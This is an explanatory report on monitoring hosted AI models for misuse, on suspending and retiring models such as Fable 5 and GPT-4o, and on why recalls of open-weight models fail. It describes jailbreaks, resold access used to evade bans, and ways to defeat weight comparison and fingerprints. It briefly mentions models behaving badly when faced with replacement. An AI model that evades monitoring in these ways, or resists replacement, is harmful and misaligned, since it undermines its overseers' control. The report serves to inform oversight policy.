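Monitoring a hosted model usually starts with a log of each request and answer, together with the account, time and internet address. Safety classifiers score the text. Other software groups suspicious exchanges by account and searches for further accounts with the same payment card, address or pattern of use. Investigators then read the requests from the most suspicious accounts and decide which accounts to close.

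A company may also ask a suspicious user for identification. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes such checks for accounts that seem to resell access or to operate from countries the company doesn't serve, such as China, Russia and Iran. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check. It also shares evidence with authorities and other companies when it considers this appropriate.

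A developer can add much of its misuse detection after launch. A new classifier can start scanning live traffic as soon as it is ready, but it can search old conversations only if the developer kept them. If investigators discover in June that a gang uses distinctive wording, they can trace it back to the winter with six months of logs, but only to May with 30 days of logs.

Developers promise some business customers by contract not to store their requests. A developer can still run a classifier on each request while processing it, but investigators have no logs to read afterwards, and changing this means renegotiating the contract. Even where logs exist, privacy promises to business customers may stop a company from sharing them, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology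 published in March as NIST AI 800-4.

Providers can also add identity checks after release, but people who opened accounts under false names can keep using them until they are checked. Some new controls don't apply to existing customers. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped API customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make the model reveal its hidden reasoning. The restriction covers only new accounts, presumably because older customers' software may depend on such edits.

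### Why companies look for patterns across accounts

A classifier can be very accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. If its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will flag 950 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones each day.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
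|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 99,999 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 99,899,001 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |

The classifier raises about 101,000 alarms a day, and fewer than one in 100 is real, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that even a tiny error rate produces about 100,000 false alarms. If each alarm took a minute to review, the company would need about 210 people working eight-hour days. Cutting the error rate to a tenth of its current level would still leave about 10,000 false alarms a day.

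Flags are much more informative when the company counts them by account. Suppose the service has 5 million accounts, each sending 20 requests a day, and 50 of those accounts send all the harmful requests. The chance that an honest account collects at least three false flags in a day is about

(20 × 19 × 18 / 6) × 0.001³ ≈ 0.0000011.

The first part counts the ways to choose three requests out of 20, and the second is the chance that the classifier wrongly flags all three. Among 5 million accounts, about six honest ones would reach three flags, along with nearly all of the 50 harmful ones. Investigators would examine about 56 accounts instead of 101,000 alarms.

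This calculation assumes that false alarms are spread randomly among honest users, but a toxicologist might trigger several every day. An attacker could also spread the 1,000 harmful requests over 1,000 accounts, so that no account received more than one flag from them. The company would then have to work out which accounts belonged to the attacker.

Patterns of use also help identify misuse when individual requests are ambiguous. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers who told Gemini to act as a security expert examining router software. Honest security experts make the same request. APT45, a hacking group linked to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known security holes and test code for exploiting them. The volume and repetition would stand out in an account's history, even if each prompt could have come from a researcher.

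### What monitoring has caught

The companies' threat reports show how much an investigator can learn from an account's history. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking operator, whom it links to state espionage, using Claude at almost every stage of an operation against more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which revealed details of how they ran the operation.

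Account records can also expose an operation that publishes little AI-made text. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives appeared to control. Local employees wrote much of its published material, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. A watermark detector would have found nothing in that material, but the operatives had used ChatGPT for other parts of the campaign.

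Investigators at AI companies sometimes need an outside tip to detect misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a group in Cambodia running investment, romance and gambling scams. Victims receive the scam messages on another company's service, where the fraud may be much easier to recognise than in a request for an AI model to improve someone's English.

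Detection can come too late to prevent harm. In one case Anthropic describes, extortionists stole an API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A strict identity check at sign-up would not have helped, because the account belonged to a genuine customer.

These reports can't show what share of misuse the companies detect, since they cover only the operations somebody found. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The companies themselves identify the culprits, and outsiders usually can't check the logs.

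Rao and colleagues examined the gaps more broadly through three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They collected experts' opinions and published findings, but did not measure how often monitoring fails. Some participants said many organisations don't check whether people use their models for purposes the terms of service forbid, including making child sexual abuse material. Others described logs scattered across computer systems, which makes it hard to reconstruct one user's activity. Even complete logs may not show what a user intended.

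### Resold access

A person banned from a hosted model can buy access through someone else's account. Anthropic describes proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then pass their customers' requests through those accounts. Google has seen similar businesses use automated registration and free trials to keep opening new accounts.

Counting flags by account is less reliable when access is resold, because one account may carry requests from hundreds of unrelated people and a criminal may spread requests across hundreds of accounts. Anthropic therefore looks for technical signs that accounts belong to the same network and tries to identify the organisation behind it, so that it can act against the whole network at once.

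The largest networks Anthropic has reported served companies that wanted to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic attributes one campaign to the Chinese company Alibaba and counted more than 151 million exchanges in it between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. OpenAI has linked more than 15,000 accounts to a distillation campaign against its own models, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its attributions would be more credible if an independent investigator had confirmed them.

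Stronger safeguards on one model can shift misuse to another. Anthropic reports that staff at Z.AI, which helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable before releasing GLM-5.3. They gave up because of Fable's safeguards and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they judged less well protected. A developer that adds monitoring to its newest model therefore has reason to add it to the older models it still offers.

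### The privacy objection

Monitoring means a company stores and sometimes reads conversations that users believed were private. Users tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets, and Rao and colleagues mention therapy apps as a particularly sensitive case. Removing names may not make users anonymous, because the times and details of their activity can identify them. Stored conversations also attract thieves, and governments can demand them.

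The exposure can extend beyond a company's own customers. After investigating the Chinese company Moonshot, Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude in ten days. The logs contained working passwords from several large Chinese companies and footage of a person under surveillance in Chengdu. The people who typed these requests had never agreed to Anthropic's terms and didn't know that Anthropic had their data.

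One reply is that software can do most of the reading. In the worked example, a company that reviewed every alarm would open about 100,000 harmless exchanges a day, whereas one that waited for three flags would look into the accounts of six honest users. Better detection can therefore reduce the number of innocent people whose messages staff read. But the company has to keep more data to link the flags, and its staff may read an honest user's whole history instead of a single message.

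Companies can also study use in aggregate. Anthropic's Clio, for example, summarises patterns across many conversations. Rao and colleagues cite its developers as saying that stronger privacy leaves less detail. A company may learn from a summary that romance scams are increasing without learning which accounts to close.

A company can limit who may open its logs and delete them after a fixed period, though deleting them also removes older evidence. It can also give banned users an explanation and a chance to appeal, which matters when most alarms are false. Rao and colleagues cite research that found little public information on whether developers do so. People who can't accept any monitoring can run an open-weight model on their own computers.

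### Looking for misuse of open-weight models

Criminals get the same privacy, and once they have downloaded a model, its developer can't cut them off by closing an account. Tse and colleagues write that the developer can no longer monitor how people deploy the model, detect patterns of abuse, or trace a particular misuse to its source.

Companies that run open-weight models for customers can monitor their own servers but not each other's, and nobody sees what happens on private computers. Misuse that this monitoring misses has to be detected from other evidence.

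**Download counts** give a rough idea of interest in a model. A sudden rise in downloads of a version modified to remove refusals might justify a closer look. But a count doesn't show how much people use the model. An automated test might download the same files every night, and counts miss copies people share by other routes.

Scans can find models or the computers that run them. Researchers can find thousands of models with weakened safeguards by searching a hosting platform for descriptions such as "uncensored", but these searches miss files with innocuous names and anything that people keep private. Scans of the internet, like the one that found 175,000 exposed computers running Ollama, can show where people run downloaded models, but not what they use them for.

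**Heritage inference** tries to work out which base model a derivative came from when its maker hasn't said. The simplest method puts the weights of two models in the same order, as two long lists *A* and *B*, and calculates

similarity = (*A* · *B*) / (length of *A* × length of *B*).

The result is close to 1 when the two lists rise and fall together and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Models that begin training from different random weights usually score near 0, even if they behave alike. Ordinary fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative usually scores close to 1 against its base model.

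Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its units and their connections, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers. Investigators can still compare properties that don't depend on the order. Comparing weights doesn't help if somebody trained a new model on the old one's answers, because the two models' weights may have nothing in common. Investigators also need the weights of both models, and they can't get them from an app that keeps its model on a private server.

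**Fingerprints** can identify a model without access to its weights. Before release, the developer trains the model to give a peculiar fixed answer to a secret phrase. If an app later gives that answer, it probably runs the model or a derivative. Using several phrases makes a coincidental match less likely. As with watermarks, fine-tuning or merging may erase the fingerprint, and the app's owner can filter out the strange reply. A developer that reveals the phrase to prove its case also tells others what to remove. The developer can't add a fingerprint to copies people already have, and a fingerprint doesn't identify the person using the model.

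Researchers can combine these clues into a map of the models that descend from one release and the applications that use them. The map could help a developer decide whom to warn about a flaw. It would be least complete for people who hide their work, and most complete for public projects whose makers name their base model. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often go through several rounds of modification in different countries, which also makes it hard to decide who is responsible for a harm.

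Logs from hosted services also provide indirect evidence of misuse, because the same people often use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the videos. Criminals' activity on a hosted model may suggest what they would do with an open-weight model of similar ability, though the most careful may avoid hosted models because of the logs.

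Sometimes the only evidence of misuse is what an attacker leaves behind. Google Threat Intelligence Group found code for bypassing the two-factor authentication of a widely used administration tool, and concluded with high confidence that criminals had used an AI model to develop it. The code had textbook formatting, long educational comments and an invented severity score. Google did not believe the model was Gemini, but did not identify which model it was. Nobody had a log of the conversation that produced the code, but Google alerted the tool's maker, and the warning may have prevented a mass attack.

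## What happens when a hosted model is taken away?

If nothing else stops people misusing a hosted model, its developer can stop running it. In an emergency, the developer may suspend the model within hours, without knowing when service will resume. When developers deprecate a model, they give customers weeks or months to test a replacement. They often deprecate old models to free chips for newer ones. In both cases, the developer can keep the weights and bring the model back later.

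### Switching a model off

A program that uses an API names the model it wants in each request. To suspend a model, the developer sets its servers to return an error for requests that name it. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded such a suspension on 12 June 2026, the day the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A script sent the model a greeting about once a minute. At 9:57 p.m. Eastern time, the model replied as usual. A minute later, the server returned an error that recommended Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

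Many customers get a model through another company, which has to cut access too. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service, Bedrock. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces a notice from 9:26 that evening, in which Amazon said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Vercel, which runs a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" the model would return.

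Withdrawing a model also disrupts the products built on it. GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to Copilot, its coding assistant, on launch day and removed it three days later. Copilot users could pick another Claude model from a menu, but companies that had written Fable's name into their own software had to find and change every reference. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) advised clients to check for indirect connections as well, such as automated agents and routing rules that might still send requests to the suspended model.

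### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing security holes. The company had restricted an earlier Mythos model in the same way since April because that model could find unknown holes in software and combine them into working attacks.

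According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the finding, and the agency concluded that users could remove Fable's guardrails (*Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude*, 2026).

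A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department, which controls exports, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. By about 10 p.m. the company had cut off everyone's access.

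Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not forbid Americans to use the models, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the only way it could comply immediately was to shut the models down for all customers.

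### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

Officials believed that the public had access to a model with exceptional hacking skills and safeguards that outsiders had already bypassed. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that senior officials described the export controls as a last resort.

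Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had never refused to fix a problem and that the government's first call had contained no details.

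The two sides also disagreed about the launch. Ten days before the shutdown, Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary process for the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Fox Business's sources said officials had told Anthropic its release would be the first test of the new approach. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the launch, while an official complained that the company knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Both statements could be true, since Anthropic had said publicly at launch that some jailbreaks would probably succeed.

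The published evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the Amazon researchers obtained. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. The most serious result in the report was code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all eight could produce such code. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that finding, and the National Security Agency's assessment is not public. Fox Business's sources described a much more serious breach, which opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Officials also had to act before anyone could be sure how much further an attacker might get.

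The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 the government had approved for access, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Some critics saw the controls as revenge for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but Sacks denied any connection.

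Lawyers questioned whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. The deemed-export rule covers the "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that access lets a foreign company copy the model by distillation. But the rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, access to a model may not count as a release just because someone could copy the model through its answers.

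A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June. In July, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the controls and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic supports a government power to block models, but wants it set out in statute, with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

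### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of approved organisations to use it, including their foreign employees, and also allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Returning Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government was worried mainly about who could use the model, because it could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

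Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services the next day, 19 days after the shutdown, and later to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mythos 5 was still available only to selected partners.

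Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The company says government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block others.

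Anthropic also proposed a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, since developers and governments had no agreed way to do this. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools stays at level 0 whatever its other scores.

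Under that rule, Amazon's finding would score at or near level 0 if, as Anthropic said, weaker models produced the same results. Officials who believed the jailbreak had given access to Mythos's skills would have scored it much higher. A shared scale alone would therefore not have settled the dispute, but it would have focused both sides on a question they could test: what the jailbroken model could do that other available tools could not.

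### What the new classifier costs legitimate users

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It has not published how many more, so the effect on users is hard to measure. Even a small increase could matter to programmers who leave the model working alone for hours, since one false alarm can switch part of a long task to a weaker model.

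Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. It had already made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifiers are meant to allow debugging and the analysis of security logs, and to block ransomware and penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic also blocks a large fraction of the tasks in between, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, though it considers them fairly low-risk. It blocks penetration testers, who have done nothing wrong, because it does not yet have good enough controls to limit such help to people it knows are legitimate.

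Security staff had complained about this before the shutdown. One told SecurityBrief UK that terms central to routine defensive work often sent requests to Opus 4.8, far more often than the false-alarm rate of about 5% they attributed to Anthropic. At launch, Anthropic had reported that more than 95% of sessions ran without any switch to Opus 4.8. That isn't a false-alarm rate, because some of the switches were justified. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security, so it is a poor measure of how often the classifiers interrupt a security team.

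After Fable's return, users also complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The new classifier could explain the coding complaints. The biology complaints probably concern an older restriction, since Fable 5 had passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 from the start. Anthropic later rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with advice from experts and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the classifier now stops far fewer harmless requests. A developer can thus reduce the harm from a hasty safeguard later, but people whose work depends on the blocked requests have to wait for the fix.

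### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI had an easier task with GPT-4o, since no government was involved and newer models were ready to replace it, but it still needed two attempts. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some had built their working habits around GPT-4o, while others had come to treat it as a friend or partner and found GPT-5 cold. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future retirement.

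OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. It announced the retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, giving subscribers 15 days' notice. *GitHub Copilot Drops Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5* (Kim, 2026) also records the removal. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users the previous autumn, so that share could have been several hundred thousand people.

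OpenAI also had reasons to want GPT-4o gone. The model's flattery had led to the rollback in April 2025. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging that the model had drawn users into delusions or self-harm. If the allegations are right, the warmth that made some users want to keep GPT-4o also made it dangerous to others, so a developer can't rely on a model's most devoted users to judge whether it is safe to keep.

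### Notice periods and pinned versions

Businesses need notice of a model change because the new model may answer the same prompt differently. API customers can often use a pinned version, a fixed release that they select by its full name. A general name such as "latest" may switch to a newer model from one day to the next. A pinned version stays the same only until the developer retires it. Anthropic has promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model.

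Companies that resell access to a model set their own removal dates, which can be sooner than the developer's. GitHub announced on 31 March 2026 that it would remove Claude Sonnet 4 from Copilot on 1 May, then moved the date to 6 May. On 31 July, it gave 32 days' notice for six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)* (2026) gave only 11 days' notice, but it covered a faster version of a model that remained available for another two months.

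The suggested replacements did not last long either. GitHub told users of Sonnet 4 to move to Sonnet 4.6, which it removed for most customers on 1 September. A team that switched on the last day in May had to switch again less than four months later. Teams that GitHub had moved from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 in February had about six and a half months before their next switch. On this schedule, a team that needs a month to test each new model would spend a good part of its year testing.

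A company can retire a model without deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses about future models. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. In some of its tests, models had also behaved badly when they faced replacement. Anthropic did not promise to keep retired models available, so a customer whose product depends on one still loses access to it. But the company could restore an old model if its replacement turned out to be worse.

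### Why weaker old versions stay available

Long notice periods help customers but keep models with old safeguards in use. When Fable's safeguards stopped them, Z.AI's staff turned to Opus 4.6, which had no classifiers to block hacking requests. GitHub kept Opus 4.6 in Copilot until September, almost three months after Fable's launch.

Many people want an old version for reasons unrelated to misuse. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that even an emergency switch from Fable 5 to another model might require new checks against their contracts, data rules, testing procedures and industry regulations. A bank that has spent months testing one model has good reason to keep it. Some customers have already paid, and GitHub kept Sonnet 4.6 for individual subscribers on annual plans.

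A developer can protect an old hosted model with a newer classifier instead of withdrawing it, though customers may see more refusals. Testing and running the classifier costs money, and the old model earns less each month, so the developer may prefer to wait for its retirement date.

### Who bears the cost of a shutdown

Anthropic cut off two models across its own service and its resellers less than five hours after the Commerce Department's letter. Most of the disruption fell on customers, who had no part in the dispute. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had suddenly lost Fable 5. Fable had been out for only three days, so few of them could have come to depend on it. The same order against a model in its second year of service would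 have done much more damage.

These consequences affect whether anyone withdraws a hosted model. Anthropic left its models running past the government's 90-minute deadline and stressed in its public objection that hundreds of millions of people had access. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Herrera and Nolan describe the controls as an existential threat to its business. OpenAI reversed its first retirement of GPT-4o within days because of protests. A model is easiest to withdraw soon after launch, before customers come to depend on it, but that is also when there is the least evidence about its faults.

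Customers can reduce the disruption by testing a substitute model in advance, preferably one from another developer. They can then redirect their requests to it in minutes. This works less well when one model is much better than the rest, as Mythos was at finding security holes.

The shutdown also strengthened the case for models that users can download. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) expected it to help open-weight developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. *Open platforms beat power plays* reports that businesses and governments were hurrying to secure AI "that no one else can terminate". European politicians drew a similar lesson. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity, which a country should not let others unplug. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe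 would do better to develop smaller, more efficient models than to match the largest American ones.

A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers would have been safe from an order like the one of 12 June, but so would criminals running the same model.

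## Why do recalls of downloadable models fail?

The developer of an open-weight model often has no list of the people who downloaded it, and each of them can make perfect copies. This makes a recall harder than it is for a carmaker, which can usually trace the owners of a faulty car and doesn't have to worry about them duplicating it. The developer and others can still cut off downloads or stop offering services that run the model, but these measures don't delete files from private computers.

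| Measure | Who can take it | What it can stop | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the official copy | The developer | Downloads from the model's own page, including automatic ones by other software | Existing copies and re-uploads |
| Copyright notice | Whoever claims to own the weights | Downloads from sites that act on such notices | Private copies and file-sharing networks |
| Licence terms | The developer, at release | Forbidden uses by businesses and people it can identify | Anonymous users, and people who never see the terms |
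| Removal by a hosting platform | The platform | Downloads of the files it finds | Copies on other sites or under other names |
| Refusal to run the model | Cloud companies | Use by customers without the necessary hardware | People with their own hardware or another provider |
| Blocking an app | Governments and app stores | Easy access to the developer's hosted service | The weights, and other apps that use them |

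### LLaMA and the limits of a copyright notice

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, only to approved researchers. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta planned to judge applications one by one and allowed only noncommercial use, partly to prevent misuse. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the weights leaked on 4chan, an anonymous forum, a week after the offer opened on 24 February. Somebody had posted them as a torrent, which people download by sending pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central copy to delete.

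Copies of LLaMA soon appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for their removal. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (20 March 2023), Meta asked GitHub to take down a repository called llama-dl. GitHub applied the request to llama-dl and its forks, 403 repositories in all, because Meta alleged that all or most of them infringed its rights to the same extent. One notice can therefore remove hundreds of repositories from a site that cooperates, but this one did not affect the torrent, which had already been circulating for more than two weeks.

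Meta's legal claim was also open to dispute. *DMCA Counter Notification* (2023), a formal reply under the same US copyright law, reached GitHub on 31 March and denied that the removed material infringed any copyright. Copyright requires a human author, but a training program sets a model's weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds no settled precedent but considers weights less likely than source code to qualify for copyright. Notices may still work because a platform may prefer removing files to arguing about them, but a developer can't be sure of winning if someone contests a notice.

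### WizardLM-2: a few hours were enough

Microsoft reacted much faster in April 2024 but still lost control of its model. Researchers at its Asian laboratory published WizardLM-2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" a required safety test, according to a news summary on Slashdot. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the weights before the deletion and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face.

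Users thanked the uploader on the page of one surviving copy. One commenter hoped that Microsoft would return and add a version with 70 billion weights that it had left out of the launch. Nobody could re-upload that version, because Microsoft had not published it.

The withdrawal also drew attention to the model. *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, published by OctoAI, a cloud company that kept running the model for customers, describes a surge of interest from people who assumed it must be toxic. OctoAI then had a testing firm, Vijil, run the kind of toxicity test Microsoft had skipped. WizardLM-2 scored 98.3 out of 100, where higher is better, and the Mixtral model that Microsoft's researchers had built it from scored 89.5. OctoAI stood to gain from a good score because it was selling access to WizardLM-2, and the tests covered insults, threats and sexual content, not skills such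 as hacking. If the scores are right, Microsoft withdrew a model that was less toxic than the freely available one it was built from.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5: a deleted page and its replacement

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator that the company Runway created with funding from Stability AI. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that a data set used to train it contained hundreds of images of child sexual abuse. Yet the model stayed on its official Hugging Face page until the end of August 2024, almost two years after its release. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), it was downloaded more than 6 million times in the month before its removal.

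The removal came shortly after the article's writers asked Hugging Face why it hosted the model. Hugging Face said it had not taken the page down and suggested they ask Runway, which did not reply. The model remained on Civitai, a platform for image generators, along with hundreds of derivatives. Civitai said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

A replacement page appeared on Hugging Face itself, with files dated 6 and 7 September, about a week after the original disappeared. In *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user called aki0327 complains that they cannot open the official page, and someone soon replies with the address of a copy "with the same content".

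Download figures suggest a larger effect on the whole population of users. In January 2025 Hugging Face listed 2.98 million monthly downloads for the replacement page, half the last figure for the original. It listed 3.77 million in April and, on a later copy of the page, 2.36 million in November.

The deletion probably caused some of this fall, since any program that fetched the model from the old address would have stopped working until somebody changed the address. But newer generators were also replacing the model, and the download counts are erratic. A companion model on the same page, for filling in parts of a picture, went from 559,000 monthly downloads in January to 3.31 million in April and 476,000 in November. Automated software can easily cause swings of that size, so the figures can't show how many people stopped using the model, or how many of them had been misusing it.

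### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Many of the files shared on Civitai are LoRAs, small add-ons that change what an image generator produces. With a LoRA trained on about 20 photographs of an actress, a user can make the generator draw her in any scene, including a pornographic one. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the decision to new laws and pressure from payment processors, and predicts that it will seriously hamper the makers of nonconsensual pornography, at least for a time. Payment processors could pressure Civitai because it charged customers, but they can't do the same to someone who shares files for free.

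Civitai announced its ban on models of real people before deleting the files, and users organised on Discord, a chat service, to save them, writing a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 of these models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* used their list to find more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. That is about a tenth of the deleted models, but the share that survived must be higher because the count leaves out copies on other sites and private computers.

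The re-uploaded files had names like "Test model", so a search for the actress's name on Hugging Face would not find them. Users looked them up on a separate website by the model's old name, old address or hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and identical files have the same hash even if their names differ. Hugging Face could use hashes to find and delete exact copies, though an uploader could avoid a match by changing the file slightly. The company did not answer 404 Media's questions, and its rules did not expressly forbid models of real people.

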